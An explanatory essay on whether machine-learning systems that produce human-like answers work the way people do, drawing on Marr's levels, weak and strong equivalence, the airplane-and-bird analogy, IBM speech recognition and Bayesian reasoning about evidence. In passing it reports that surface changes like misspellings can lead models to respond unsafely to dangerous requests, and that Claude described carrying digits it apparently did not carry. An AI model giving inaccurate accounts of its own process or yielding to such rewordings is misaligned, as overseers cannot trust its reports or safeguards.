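# Human-like outputs and human-like processes in machine learning: the "airplanes don't flap their wings" argument

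## What it means for a machine to work the way a person does

Saying that a machine does something "the way people do" can mean several different things. Machine-learning systems now translate, label photographs, solve word problems and hold conversations, which not long ago only people did well. This can suggest that the systems work the way people do, and the usual reply is that airplanes fly without flapping their wings. Both the inference and the reply depend on this ambiguous phrase, and a simple addition problem is enough to distinguish its meanings.

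A person and a chatbot asked for 36 + 59 will both answer 95. The person probably added 6 and 9, wrote down the 5, carried the 1 and then added the tens, though many people would add 36 and 60 and subtract 1. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic's general-audience account of research on its model Claude, starts with two guesses about how the model does it. Claude might have memorized a large table of sums, or it might follow the longhand method taught in schools. The account reports that Claude instead makes a rough estimate of the total and, in parallel, calculates the last digit exactly. The answer 95 is consistent with all of these methods.

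Asking a model or a person to explain an answer doesn't reveal much about how they reached it. When the researchers asked Claude how it had arrived at 95, it described carrying the 1. That clearly didn't describe the paths they had seen inside the model, although their method captures only a fraction of what happens there and may have missed something. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn to do sums without such a guide. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn similarly warned, in *Constraining Functional Architecture* (1984), that people who think aloud while solving a problem leave steps out and sometimes rationalize afterwards. For both models and people, investigators therefore need other ways to study the *process*, meaning the steps and internal states that lead from input to output.

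### Neural networks and language models

One could look up a pocket calculator's method because an engineer chose it, but nobody chose a method for Claude. Claude is a neural network, which is a very large number of simple units joined by links. Each link has a number called its weight. A unit multiplies the activity of each unit that feeds into it by the weight on the link between them, adds up the results, and becomes more or less active accordingly. Numbers representing the input go in at one end, and numbers representing the output come out at the other. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, point out that this basic idea has stayed the same since the field began. The networks have grown, however, and can now have millions, billions or trillions of weights.

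Training sets the weights, which start out more or less random and produce useless outputs. A training program runs the network on an example, compares the output with the one wanted, works out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would narrow the gap, and shifts all the weights a little in the right direction. It then repeats this with another example. The quantity this procedure improves is called the *training objective*.

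A language model is a network trained to predict the next token (a word, part of a word or symbol) in a text. Given "The capital of France is", it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and training raises the probability of the one that came next in the original. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens, whereas a person learns a language from roughly 10 to 100 million words, according to estimates that Griffiths and colleagues cite. To produce an answer, the model picks a probable token, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers usually train the model further, for example to follow instructions, but they don't write in a procedure for addition. If the training text contains "36 + 59 =" followed by "95", the objective favors any weights that make "95" probable there, including weights that amount to carrying the 1 and many that don't.

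### Marr's three levels

Most discussions of this problem use terms from the vision scientist David Marr, whose book *Vision* (1982) distinguished three levels of questions about any system that processes information. The *computational* level concerns what problem the system solves and what counts as a correct solution. The *algorithmic* level concerns the steps it takes and the representations it uses, which are internal patterns that encode something about its input. The *implementation* level concerns the physical material that carries out those steps.

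The University of Edinburgh's *Marr's Levels of Analysis* summarizes Marr's example of a cash register. The computational level is the theory of addition: adding zero changes nothing, the order and grouping of the numbers don't matter, and there are inverses. At the algorithmic level, the machine adds the least significant digits first and carries if the sum exceeds 9. The implementation level consists of wires and transistors.

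Put the schoolchild, the cash register and Claude side by side. All three agree at the computational level, at least on the sums they get right. The child and the cash register also agree on the algorithm, since both carry, although one runs on neurons and the other on transistors. Claude runs on transistors like the cash register and, on Anthropic's account, adds like neither of them. So likeness at one level is a poor guide to likeness at another. (There is a trap here. The chips underneath Claude add numbers constantly, because that is how they work out the activity of each unit. But those sums are not the model's way of adding 36 and 59, any more than the firing of a single neuron is the child's.)

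Engineers have good reasons not to copy the methods of arithmetic taught in school. Pylyshyn, in *What is Cognitive Science?*, notes that computers routinely do arithmetic by other means, using binary numbers and operations that suit the hardware. In binary, 36 is 100100 and 59 is 111011, and a carry happens when a column exceeds 1. Marr (1976), in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, held that the choice of algorithm depends on the problem and on the mechanisms available. That gives some reason to expect a brain and a chip to use different algorithms for the same problem, though it doesn't show that they must.

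The levels also separate different kinds of failure. Pylyshyn gives examples from an old desk calculator. Faint printing needs an electrical or mechanical explanation. Why large numbers take longer than small ones depends on the algorithm. The last digit is sometimes off by one from the answer worked out by hand because the calculator's storage registers hold only so many digits. Someone who knew only that the calculator does arithmetic correctly could not have predicted any of this.

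### Weak and strong equivalence

Philosophers of psychology use a narrower distinction. Two systems are *weakly equivalent* if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and *strongly equivalent* if they also use the same procedure to produce them. Plainer names are *input-output equivalence* and *process equivalence*, where the second means running the same algorithm over the same kind of representations. By the early 1970s, philosophers already associated the distinction with Jerry Fodor's *Psychological Explanation* (1968), as the references in Rosenberg and Mackintosh (1974) show. Pylyshyn later made it central to his account of cognitive science, with a slightly stricter standard for strong equivalence. As *Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition* (Dawson, 2022) explains, he also requires the two systems to build the algorithm from the same basic operations.

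The philosopher David Buller gives an exact version. For Buller, in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, two weakly equivalent procedures are strongly equivalent when every intermediate state of one has exactly one counterpart in the other, and the transitions match: if one procedure moves from state A to state B, the other moves from A's counterpart to B's. His example comes from another philosopher, Owen Flanagan. A computer receives a number *n* and returns

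(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)(*n* − 4)(*n* − 5) + *n*.

Suppose a program computes (*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)(*n* − 4)(*n* − 5) + *n*. For 1 to 5 it returns the number it received, because one of the brackets is always zero. For 6 it returns 126. If the program instead finished by adding (2*n* − *n*), its outputs would be the same for every input, but the machine would pass through different states, doubling *n* and then subtracting *n*. Flanagan thought both formulas should probably count as genuine explanations of the computer's behavior. Buller replies that they can't both be true as claims about what the computer does. He seems right if the question is about process, but someone who only cares about outputs can accept both formulas. The same issue arises for any computable function, since each can be computed in indefinitely many ways.

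The definition of strong equivalence doesn't settle how finely to divide a process into steps. Two children who both carry when adding, one working down each column and the other working up, pass through different states, so whether they use the same algorithm depends on how much detail the description includes. Pylyshyn's chapter takes up a warning from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who studied human problem-solving in the 1970s, that too coarse a description hides important processing within a single step, while too fine a description loses the pattern because the reason for each small step lies in a larger plan. Pylyshyn offers tests for choosing the level of detail but no guarantee that they agree. Some disagreements about whether a machine works like a person are therefore probably about which level to use.

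Taken strictly, weak equivalence requires matching outputs for every possible input, and nobody has tested people and chatbots on every possible input. ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966, imitated a psychotherapist by fitting the user's sentences into templates to produce replies. Some users were very hard to convince that it was not human. The match held only over the conversations people happened to have with it, though Dawson uses ELIZA as a textbook case of weak equivalence without strong equivalence.

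### Four senses of "human-like"

Calling a system human-like can mean that it gives the same answers as people, makes the same errors, represents things in a similar way, or runs the same algorithm. None of these settles whether the system is conscious or matters morally.

A calculator gives the same answers as a competent adult but makes different errors. An adult who forgets to carry gets 85 for 36 + 59, while a calculator is occasionally off by one in the last digit of a long result. Human errors can be systematic. Pylyshyn's chapter describes BUGGY, a model of children's subtraction, whose makers found that seemingly random mistakes made sense once they assumed the children were following many detailed rules. For example, a child who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger will write 23 for 42 − 25 and 45 for 81 − 46. A system that makes the same mistakes resembles the child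 in a way that a calculator does not.

Still, shared errors don't guarantee similar representations. People holding letters in mind tend to confuse the ones that sound alike, and psychologists have taken this as evidence that short-term memory stores letters in a form based on sound. A program could reproduce these confusions from a table of how often people mix up each pair, without representing sound at all. A single shared error is even weaker evidence. A procedure that joined an exact last digit to a rough estimate of the total might sometimes produce 85, like the forgetful adult, but it might also produce 105, which can't result from forgetting a carry.

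As for representations, people take longer to say which of two numbers is larger when the numbers are close together, one of several effects that psychologists explain by a "mental number line". Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, report that language models and their relatives show these effects too, when researchers treat the distance between a model's internal patterns as a stand-in for human response time. They add that such results can change with the choice of layer and of distance measure. (In three mid-sized models Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found numbers laid out along a helix, so a line is at best part of the story.)

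Two systems can represent information identically and still process it with different algorithms. In the 1960s the psychologist Saul Sternberg showed people a short list of digits, then a single digit, and asked whether it had been on the list. A person could search the remembered list and stop at a match, or search to the end every time. Both methods use the same remembered list and give the same answers, but their timing differs. If people stopped at a match, each extra item on the list would add only half as much time to a "yes" as to a "no". Dawson and Buller both recount that people's response times fitted the search that always goes to the end, though a programmer would ordinarily write the one that stops.

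The four senses also don't form a strict hierarchy. A tired child and a cash register both carry digits when they add, but only the child makes mistakes from fatigue. The examples do support Shah and colleagues' conclusion that a good behavioral fit is not enough for these models to explain the mind, because a model can match people at Marr's computational level and still differ from them at the algorithmic level.

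### Why it matters for prediction

People constantly predict one another by assuming a shared process. Pylyshyn's essay gives the example of an audience at a lecture. Anyone who knew what these people wanted, and what they believed about the time and place, could have predicted that they would turn up. He doubts that scientific psychology often predicts so reliably. People's answers can be predicted in much the same way. A pupil who solves 36 + 59 by carrying will almost certainly manage 47 + 38. Someone who understands "dogs chase cats" also understands "cats chase dogs", and Griffiths and colleagues, retelling this example, say it would be odd to find a human for whom that failed.

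Users form expectations about a chatbot by the same habit. When it gives a good answer, they expect it to do next what a person who gave that answer would do. That prediction depends on some degree of process equivalence, but users have seen only an output. Similarly, anyone who watched Flanagan's computer return 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 would predict 6, but the next number differs from 6 by 120.

Longer observation under the same conditions doesn't necessarily help. Pylyshyn imagines a sealed box that emits electrical pulses, in which a single pulse nearly always follows a double one, except after one particular longer pattern, when the order reverses. An observer could record this for months and build a model that reproduces it perfectly. But the box is transmitting English words in Morse code, and the pattern comes from the spelling rule "*i* before *e* except after *c*". If the box transmitted German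 instead, the pattern would disappear, even with the same wiring.

Whether today's language models are like this is partly an empirical question, and the evidence is mixed. Griffiths and colleagues judge that large models that can handle "dogs chase cats" can mostly handle "cats chase dogs" too, and that the gap between networks and people in this respect is smaller than it has ever been. They also report that capitalization, misspellings or a change of tone can lead a model to respond unsafely to a dangerous request. We wouldn't expect such changes to sway a person who had just refused the same request. They leave open how far a match in behavior requires a match in mechanism.

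## The comparison between airplanes and birds

People have compared intelligent machines to airplanes since at least the early 1960s. In his essay *Attitudes Toward Intelligent Machines*, Paul Armer of the RAND Corporation argued that behaving intelligently doesn't make a machine equivalent to a brain, just as flying doesn't make an airplane equivalent to a bird. This is hard to dispute, since two things can do the same job by different processes. But engineers, philosophers and people worried about AI have since used the comparison for different purposes, some of which it suits much better than others.

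### Two speech recognizers at IBM

In 1961 IBM engineer William Dersch presented Shoebox, a 31-transistor machine that recognized the ten spoken digits and six command words such as "plus" and "subtotal". Dersch considered it inappropriate for a machine to rely on the features of speech that people respond to, such as pitch. IBM's *Speech recognition*, a company history, cites a *Time* article from that year in which he compared this approach to copying a bird's feathers to design an airplane. Shoebox instead sorted sounds into voiced ones, like "a" and "m", and frictional ones, like "f" and "v", and identified each word by its pattern of the two. To distinguish words with similar patterns, such as "one" and "nine", it also separated weak friction from strong.

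Frederick Jelinek, who led a later speech group at IBM, made the same comparison to the company's magazine in 1987. He thought it was wrong to ask a machine to emulate people. He said that machines move on wheels, and added, "If a machine has to fly, it does so as an airplane does." His group wrote down how its recognizer worked, so anyone can check how closely it copied a human listener.

### How the later recognizer worked

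For a recorded sound *A*, the recognizer had to find the most probable string of words *W*, meaning the one with the highest P(*W*|*A*). Bayes's rule turns this probability around:

P(*W*|*A*) = P(*A*|*W*) P(*W*) / P(*A*)

The denominator is the same for every candidate, so dropping it doesn't change which one is most probable. The recognizer therefore looked for the *W* that maximizes P(*A*|*W*) P(*W*). The first factor, the acoustic model, is the probability that someone saying those words would produce that sound. The second, the language model, is the probability that someone would say those words. According to Jelinek's own history of the work, *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* (2009), both terms came from IBM. "They lost their luggage" and "they lost there luggage" sound the same, so only the language model can distinguish them, because people rarely write "lost there luggage".

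The group estimated P(*W*) by counting. It treated each word as depending only on the two words before it, and counted three-word sequences in a body of text. To take some invented numbers, if the text contains "lost their" 200 times and "lost their luggage" 10 times, the estimate for "luggage" after "lost their" is 10/200, or 0.05. But a vocabulary of 5,000 words, which is what the group chose, allows 125 billion three-word sequences, and most of them will never turn up. If "lost their umbrella" isn't in the text, its estimate is zero, and the recognizer will get the sentence wrong however clearly someone says it. So the group blended three estimates:

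λ₃ *f*(word | previous two) + λ₂ *f*(word | previous one) + λ₁ *f*(word)

Each *f* is a relative frequency in the text, and the λs are weights that add up to 1. Suppose the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, "umbrella" follows "their" one time in a thousand, and one word in 50,000 is "umbrella". The probability of "umbrella" after "lost their" is then 0 + 0.0003 + 0.000002, which is small but no longer zero.

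The system turned each hundredth of a second of the recording into one symbol from a fixed set (200 symbols in the group's first version). Each word had a hidden Markov model, a chain of states with probabilities for moving between them and for the symbols produced along the way. The system used these probabilities to compute P(*A*|*W*). A 5,000-word vocabulary allows about 10³⁷ ten-word sequences, too many to try, so the system used a search procedure that was not guaranteed to find the best one.

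Very little of this could be said to copy how people listen. People presumably don't turn speech into a hundred symbols a second, or choose between "their" and "there" from a table of counts. Unlike a human typist, the system also needed speakers to pause between words, and it needed an acoustic model trained separately for each speaker.

The recognizer's formula, however, also applies to human listeners, because anyone who hears an ambiguous sound has to weigh how well each candidate fits the sound against how likely someone was to say it. At Marr's computational level, the recognizer and the listener may well be solving the same problem, using different algorithms.

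The group also used knowledge about human language. It built its word models from a lexicon of pronunciations. Jelinek recalls that a linguist on the team promised to "just make a little grammar" and never did. Even so, he says, his colleagues felt sure a grammatical approach would beat three-word counts. In 1987, the year of his remark about flying, they commissioned a large collection of hand-parsed English sentences from the University of Lancaster. They also hoped that using parts of speech would improve the language model, but found that it didn't. They seem to have been happy to use ideas from the study of language as long as they could turn them into statistics.

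### Engineers, critics and observers

Dersch and Jelinek were advising engineers that they don't have to copy people to build something that does what people do. The advice holds if another method works, and a working recognizer shows that one does. It doesn't imply that copying people would fail. Banerjee (2025), in *When Planes Fly Better than Birds*, gives newer examples, including AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and GPT-style language models, and concludes that raw performance doesn't require human-like reasoning. AlphaFold is a fair example, since people don't work out protein shapes in their heads. The argument is weaker for language models because it assumes that their reasoning is non-human.

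Armer aims his version at critics who deny that a machine can do something because it does it differently. Hayes and Ford, in *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), develop the argument at length to criticize the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. They argue that no aircraft would pass an equivalent test for flight, yet nobody concludes that airplanes don't fly. An airplane can reach three times the speed of sound, but it probably can't land on a branch or scoop a fish out of the sea.

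This works well for flying because we judge flying by what happens in the air, but some words for mental abilities may be different. When Shoebox added up a row of spoken numbers, Dersch told his audience that "the machine has understood my voice". Everyone present could agree that it had typed the right digits. Whether a machine with 31 transistors had understood anything depends on whether "understand" means getting the right result or getting it in a particular way, and the comparison with airplanes doesn't settle that. Calling something a flying machine also doesn't oblige anyone to treat it in a certain way, but Whitby (1997) argues in *Why The Turing Test is AI's Biggest Blind Alley* that calling something intelligent has a moral and social side, since people think they should treat intelligent things in certain ways.

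Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, also use the comparison to warn against expecting human traits in a machine. *The Same Work Can Be Done in Many Different Ways*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book, points out that someone who had seen only birds might think every flying device must flap, and that someone who had seen only human arms might expect a robot arm to bleed. Someone who knew only neurons, which need about a millisecond to reset after firing, might expect any small computing element to need a rest too, but transistors can switch about 800 million times faster.

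These examples are convincing because we know how transistors and robot arms work. A robot arm won't bleed because it is made of steel and motors. But the same page says that nobody knows how modern AIs work inside, and still concludes that an AI would turn out to work "in a completely different way" from a brain. Its examples support only a narrower claim about implementation. We know enough about chips to rule out tired transistors, but that doesn't rule out that a network has learned some of the steps a person uses.

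### What flight proves

Airplanes show that one function can have more than one mechanism, which philosophers call multiple realizability. They don't show that any particular system has an unusual mechanism; bats also fly, and they flap their wings. If all you know about something is that it flies, the existence of airplanes is a good reason to doubt that it must flap, but no reason to be certain that it doesn't. So "airplanes don't flap their wings" is a good reply to "it talks like a person, so it must think like a person", but a bad argument that it doesn't think like a person.

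Birds and airplanes also have more in common than the slogan suggests, because they obey the same aerodynamics. Armer stressed this, as do Hayes and Ford, who note that the theory applies equally to air flowing over metal and over feathers. Once engineers understood the airfoil, the cross-section that gives a wing its lift, they could recognize one in a gull's wing. Flying machines sometimes helped people understand birds. Whitby recounts that in 1928, when a glider first climbed in a column of warm rising air, many biologists still thought that birds could soar because the sun heated the air inside their hollow bones.

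An observer who knew some aerodynamics could make reasonable predictions about two flying things without knowing whether either one flapped its wings. To make similar predictions about minds, we would need an equivalent of aerodynamics. Hayes and Ford think that computer science is that equivalent. Whitby, writing two years later, thinks AI still needs an account of intelligence that refers to neither humans nor machines. Whitby seems closer to the truth, at least for present purposes. A theory of lift predicts how much weight a wing will carry, but the theory of computation, which describes what any computer could do in principle, doesn't predict which sums a given network will get wrong.

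### What the Wright brothers took from birds

The story often comes with the moral that people learned to fly once they stopped imitating nature. Hayes and Ford write that progress came when inventors abandoned imitation, and that nobody discovered the airfoil in nature. Whitby grants that serious pioneers studied birds but calls direct imitation relatively fruitless. The moral has some support in Hayes and Ford's examples of an American patent for a feathered flying suit and a textbook on airplane design that still featured flapping wings in 1911.

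The historical record is more complicated, because nature had at least some part in the development of the curved wing. Hansen (2003), in the NASA history *The Wind and Beyond*, describes how George Cayley, the English pioneer of the early 1800s, showed that the curved shape of a trout met little resistance in water, which led experimenters to try the shape on aircraft. Otto Lilienthal, the German engineer whose gliders Hayes and Ford themselves describe as based on bird anatomy, then found that curved wings gave much more lift than flat ones, though he couldn't say why.

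Watching birds also influenced how the Wright brothers kept their machines level. On 13 May 1900, more than three years before the first powered flight, Wilbur Wright wrote to Octave Chanute, a fellow glider experimenter, that Lilienthal's method of balancing by shifting his weight was inadequate. He thought so partly because he had watched birds and believed they used "more positive and energetic methods". A buzzard tipped over by a gust seemed to right itself by twisting one wing tip up and the other down, and he planned to use the same principle in his glider. That autumn, in his *Observations on Soaring*, he noted that buzzards, which hold their wings in a shallow V, had more trouble in strong winds than hawks, which hold theirs level.

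His brother Orville later played this down. *The Critical Twist* (Callander, 1989) reports that Orville could think of nothing original the brothers had learned from birds. He compared learning from birds to learning magic from a magician, where once you know the trick, you see things you had missed. The letter of 1900 is better evidence of what Wilbur thought at the time, but it can't prove Orville wrong. According to the Smithsonian's *Wing Warping*, the brothers had already designed a kite with twisting wings in the summer of 1899, after Wilbur idly squeezed the corners of an empty inner-tube box. The buzzards may have given him the idea and the box may have shown him how to build it, which is roughly the Smithsonian's account, or he may have understood the buzzards only once he had the idea.

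The Wright brothers couldn't get their lift figures from birds, so they had to measure lift themselves. Wilbur told Chanute in October 1901 that when they balanced a curved surface against a flat one on a bicycle wheel, they needed an angle of 18 degrees, although it should have been 5 according to Lilienthal's table.

The Wrights didn't copy feathers or flapping, but they probably copied birds' method of balancing, or at least ended up with the same one. If Wilbur was right about buzzards, the first airplane stayed level the way a bird does, though it moved forward differently. So airplanes can share a mechanism with birds even though they don't flap their wings. A network could similarly resemble a person in one part of a task and not in another.

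### Wings that people designed and networks that people trained

Early in the twentieth century, airplane designers often shaped wings without any theory, sometimes with fatal results. In this respect they resembled people who train neural networks today and find out afterwards what works. Hansen says that aeronautical practice largely kept pace with theory and was sometimes ahead of it, which was unusual for a science-based technology. A common objection to the comparison, that airplane designers worked from a theory of lift while nobody has such a theory for neural networks, is therefore only half true of early aviation.

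The more important difference is that the designers, with or without a theory, chose the parts. An airliner's builders know without an experiment that it doesn't flap its wings, because they didn't give it a mechanism for flapping. IBM's speech recognizer is an intermediate case. Its probabilities came from data, but people chose the three-word counts and the search procedure, so we can tell from the design that it didn't work like a listener. Nobody chose how a modern language model adds 36 and 59, so we can't tell from its design whether it carries the 1.

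Training also often uses human output, which has no counterpart in the history of the airplane. If engineers had built a machine with billions of adjustable joints and adjusted them repeatedly until its movements matched recordings of birds, it might have ended up flapping, or it might have found some other way to produce the same movements. The fact that ordinary airplanes don't flap would not have shown which it did.

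## What the same output shows about the process behind it

A system can give the same answers as people without working the way people do. A machine that carried the 1 would answer 95 to 36 + 59, and Claude also answers 95, but according to Anthropic it doesn't carry. Inferring a human-like process from human-like answers is the mistake logicians call affirming the consequent. The argument starts from "if A, then B" (if a system works as people do, its answers will match people's), observes B, and concludes A.

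Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, find this mistake in research that uses neural networks as models of the brain. Some researchers report that a network correlates with human behavior or brain scans, then claim that it explains how the brain does the task. Guest and Martin reconstruct this reasoning as a valid argument by starting from the premise that if a model correlates with human data, it does what people do. They doubt that anyone would defend this premise if asked. People actually believe the reverse, that a model that does what people do will correlate with human data.

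The premise would be true if human-like outputs could come only from a human-like process. The reason to doubt this is multiple realizability, which means that different processes can produce the same result, as they do when airplanes and birds fly. Guest and Martin give the example of two clocks that look the same from outside, one clockwork and one digital. Anyone who inferred from their matching faces that they work the same way would conclude that the digital clock needs winding. Guest and Martin use the philosopher John Norton's account of when such inferences work. The melting point of one sample of a chemical element holds for every other sample because an element is uniform. Wax can be a mixture of different things, so one piece is a poor guide to the next. As far as anyone knows in advance, systems that can add also vary in this way, so how one of them works is a poor guide to how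 another does.

Unlike the argument from a match, the argument from a mismatch is valid. If working as people do guarantees matching outputs, then a system whose outputs don't match doesn't work as people do. Yet Guest and Martin observe that researchers who accept matches as support rarely accept mismatches as refutation. One of their examples is a network that labels a photo of a panda as a gibbon after the photo is altered in a way people can't see. Researchers usually respond that the network needs different training or an extra mechanism, or that the error is human-like too.

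I think the complaint is fair, up to a point.

A mismatch between the outputs of two systems refutes only the claim that they work alike at every step, which hardly anyone makes. A network could share most of the steps of human vision and go wrong at one of them. It is harder to defend counting every match as full evidence of a similar process while explaining away every mismatch.

Guest and Martin also note that inference to the best explanation has the same logical form as affirming the consequent. A doctor who infers measles from a rash reasons this way, and science could hardly do without it. This kind of inference works only when there are good explanations to compare. So a match between a model's output and a human's can still be evidence of a similar process, and the strength of that evidence depends on what else could have produced the match.

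### Block's lookup table

Gilestro's *The Mimicry Trap* describes a machine that the philosopher Ned Block imagined in 1981, which stores a response to every possible conversation in a table. The machine looks up the conversation so far and gives the stored reply, so it passes Turing's test without working anything out. Even output that matches a human's in every conversation therefore doesn't logically imply a human-like process.

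Gilestro, a neurobiologist, objects that the table would be larger than the observable universe, and rough arithmetic supports this. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ strings of 100 tokens. Even if only ten tokens could sensibly come next at each point, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ strings, while the observable universe has roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block's logical point still holds, but such a table can't explain how any real chatbot works.

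Gilestro makes a similar argument about actual models. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B takes up about 140 gigabytes, and he estimates its training text at 4 to 15 terabytes, or 30 to 100 times as much. He concludes that the model can't simply be storing the text, so it must be extracting regularities from it. That seems right, though a model could still memorize many individual passages, and the regularities it extracts needn't be the ones people use.

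A system could plausibly pass a narrow addition test by using a lookup table. There are only 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and a network could memorize them all, but there are nearly 10²⁰ sums of two ten-digit numbers. Correct answers to a random selection of long sums are therefore good evidence against memorization, but they don't show which general method the system uses.

### How much a match is worth

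Bayes's rule, which IBM's speech recognizer used to choose between words, can also compare explanations of an output. Let *H* be the hypothesis that a system uses a human-like process, *R* the hypothesis that it uses some other process, and *E* the observed output. In its odds form the rule is

P(*H*|*E*) / P(*R*|*E*) = [P(*H*) / P(*R*)] × [P(*E*|*H*) / P(*E*|*R*)]

The odds after seeing the output equal the odds before, multiplied by how much more probable the output is under *H* than under *R*.

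The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose we give a probability of 0.20 to the hypothesis that a new system adds the way a schoolchild does. The starting odds are 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. The system then passes a standard arithmetic test, which a human-like process would pass with probability 0.95 and another process with probability 0.80. The odds rise to 0.25 × 0.95/0.80, or about 0.30, which is a probability of about 0.23, so the pass is almost no evidence that the system adds the way a schoolchild does.

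Suppose instead that the system makes a characteristic human error, such as dropping a carry and answering 85. If a human-like process would make this error with probability 0.70 and another process with probability 0.10, the odds that the system's process is human-like rise from 0.25 to 1.75, and the probability from 0.20 to about 0.64. The human-like process was more likely to pass the test than to make the error, but the error is much better evidence for it because other processes would rarely make it.

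Failing the standard test would have lowered the odds to 0.25 × 0.05/0.20, and the probability to about 0.06. In this example, a failure moves the estimate much further than a pass, which is a good reason not to explain failures away.

The probability of the output under rival processes is hard to estimate, because it depends on which rivals anyone has thought of. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, argue that feedback mechanisms might not be necessary for some visual reasoning, contrary to earlier suggestions. If so, success at such a task is weaker evidence of feedback than it seemed. A model also gains little support from fitting a result if it is flexible enough to have fitted a conflicting one. Guest and Martin quote the psychologist Dominic Massaro, who complained in 1988 that a single neural network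 could simulate results implying mutually exclusive psychological processes.

Training on human output also changes the probabilities. A network trained on sums people had written, including their mistakes, might learn to reproduce dropped-carry errors without using the carrying procedure. If that raised the probability of the error under *R* from 0.10 to 0.60, seeing the error would raise our estimate only to about 0.23, no more than the standard test did. The same difficulty affects Centaur, a language model that researchers trained on people's choices in psychology experiments. Error consistency measures how much more two systems err on the same items than would be expected from their accuracies alone. It corrects for chance agreement, but not for agreement learned from human data.

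### Can behavior count for nothing?

People readily see minds in machines, as ELIZA's users did, which might seem a good reason to ignore behavior altogether. *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias* (Rushing, 2024) attributes a rule of this kind to several critics of AI, including Emily Bender, Alexander Koller and Gary Marcus. The rule is that behavior is no evidence of a cognitive ability unless there is a theoretical reason to expect the ability. For example, a system might need a connection between its words and things in the world before its behavior counts as evidence.

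A critic can't coherently hold the version of the rule in which failures count against an ability but successes never count for it. Our present estimate should equal the average of the estimates we expect to have after the test, weighted by how likely each result is, so anyone who would lower their estimate after a failure has to raise it, at least slightly, after a pass. In the arithmetic example, a pass has a probability of 0.83 and would raise our estimate to 0.23, while a failure has a probability of 0.17 and would lower it to 0.06. The weighted average is 0.20, which is our estimate before the test.

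Rushing therefore considers a more careful version. Behavior alone leaves the probability of the ability unchanged, but it becomes informative once we know whether the special feature is present. A pass raises the probability of the ability in a system with the feature, a failure lowers it in a system without the feature, and a pass counts for more when the feature is present. Rushing proves that anyone who accepts all this must think the feature *more* probable after a failure than after a pass. Some invented probabilities that a system understands language show why:

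| | Passes the test | Fails the test |
|---|---|---|
| Has the feature | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Lacks the feature | 0.3 | 0.1 |

If behavior alone is no evidence of understanding, the overall probability of understanding must be the same after a pass or a failure, say 0.5. After a pass, the probabilities with and without the feature, 0.9 and 0.3, average to 0.5 only if the feature has a probability of one third. After a failure, 0.6 and 0.1 average to 0.5 only if it has a probability of 0.8. Rushing points out that, by this reasoning, a trash can becomes more likely to grasp what words refer to when it fails to answer our questions.

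The proof works against anyone who is unsure whether the feature is present, but not against someone who is certain that language models lack it and that understanding requires it. That person assigns understanding a probability of zero whatever the model does. Bender and her co-authors come close to this position in a passage Rushing quotes, where they say that no actual language understanding is taking place. The disagreement is then about whether such certainty is justified, which the theorem can't settle.

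Rushing also rejects the milder rule that behavior is *very little* evidence. He argues that it usually leads to the same absurdity unless we assume that the behavior is very common, which he thinks is implausible for sophisticated behavior. This is less convincing, since the arithmetic test was weak evidence because most systems under consideration would pass it. It would be strange to expect most trash cans to pass, but not most language models. A critic can reasonably call a particular test weak, but should say which other processes would pass it and can't assume that every test is weak.

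### Performance and competence

So far "working as people do" has meant sharing a process, but many arguments are about whether a machine has an ability at all. Psychologists distinguish *competence*, the underlying capacity, from *performance*, what someone does on a particular occasion. A student can get a good test score by cheating, without knowing the material, or a bad one because they panicked. The psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction to machines in 2020. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* summarizes him as arguing that scores may not reflect competence because researchers give people and machines the tasks in different ways.

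Millière and Rathkopf (2024) complain in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* that researchers use this distinction mostly to discount language models' successes and seldom to excuse their failures. One of their examples concerns sentences with nested clauses, where a verb has to agree with a distant subject. Yair Lakretz and colleagues found that people did better than language models on these sentences. Andrew Lampinen pointed out that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had none. When he put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

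The way a model is tested can also affect the result. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank used two methods to test whether a model distinguishes "every child has studied" from "every child have studied". They asked it which sentence was better, and they checked which one it assigned a higher probability. Comparing the probabilities often gave better results. Like many people, a model can apparently track grammar without being good at answering questions about it.

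Excuses like this could protect any claim of competence from any failure, so they need evidence of their own. Lampinen had some, because performance improved when he removed the obstacle. The evidence is less clear in a dispute about letter puzzles. Taylor Webb and colleagues found that models could match people on puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell found that the models did worse when the alphabet was shuffled. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions, which the models did badly without a tool. One check is to supply the tool and see whether performance recovers. If it does, the original failure was poor evidence against an ability to draw analogies, though someone could still argue that tracking positions is part of that ability.

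Millière and Rathkopf also criticize what they call mechanistic chauvinism, the assumption that a method must lack generality if it isn't the human one. They compare a model that has memorized a large table of sums with one that has learned a general algorithm different from ours. The first model fails on any sum missing from its table, but the second may handle new sums better than we do. The second model can add even though its method isn't ours, just as airplanes can fly without flapping their wings.

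*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes two opposite errors. Anthropomorphism is reading human tendencies into a model too easily, and "anthropodenial", the primatologist Frans de Waal's word, is dismissing a capacity because it doesn't take a recognizably human form. A subtler way to underrate machines is to hold them to a standard that people don't meet. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) gives the example of expecting a network to score almost perfectly on a grammar test while ignoring the errors people make.

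### The dispute over mimicry

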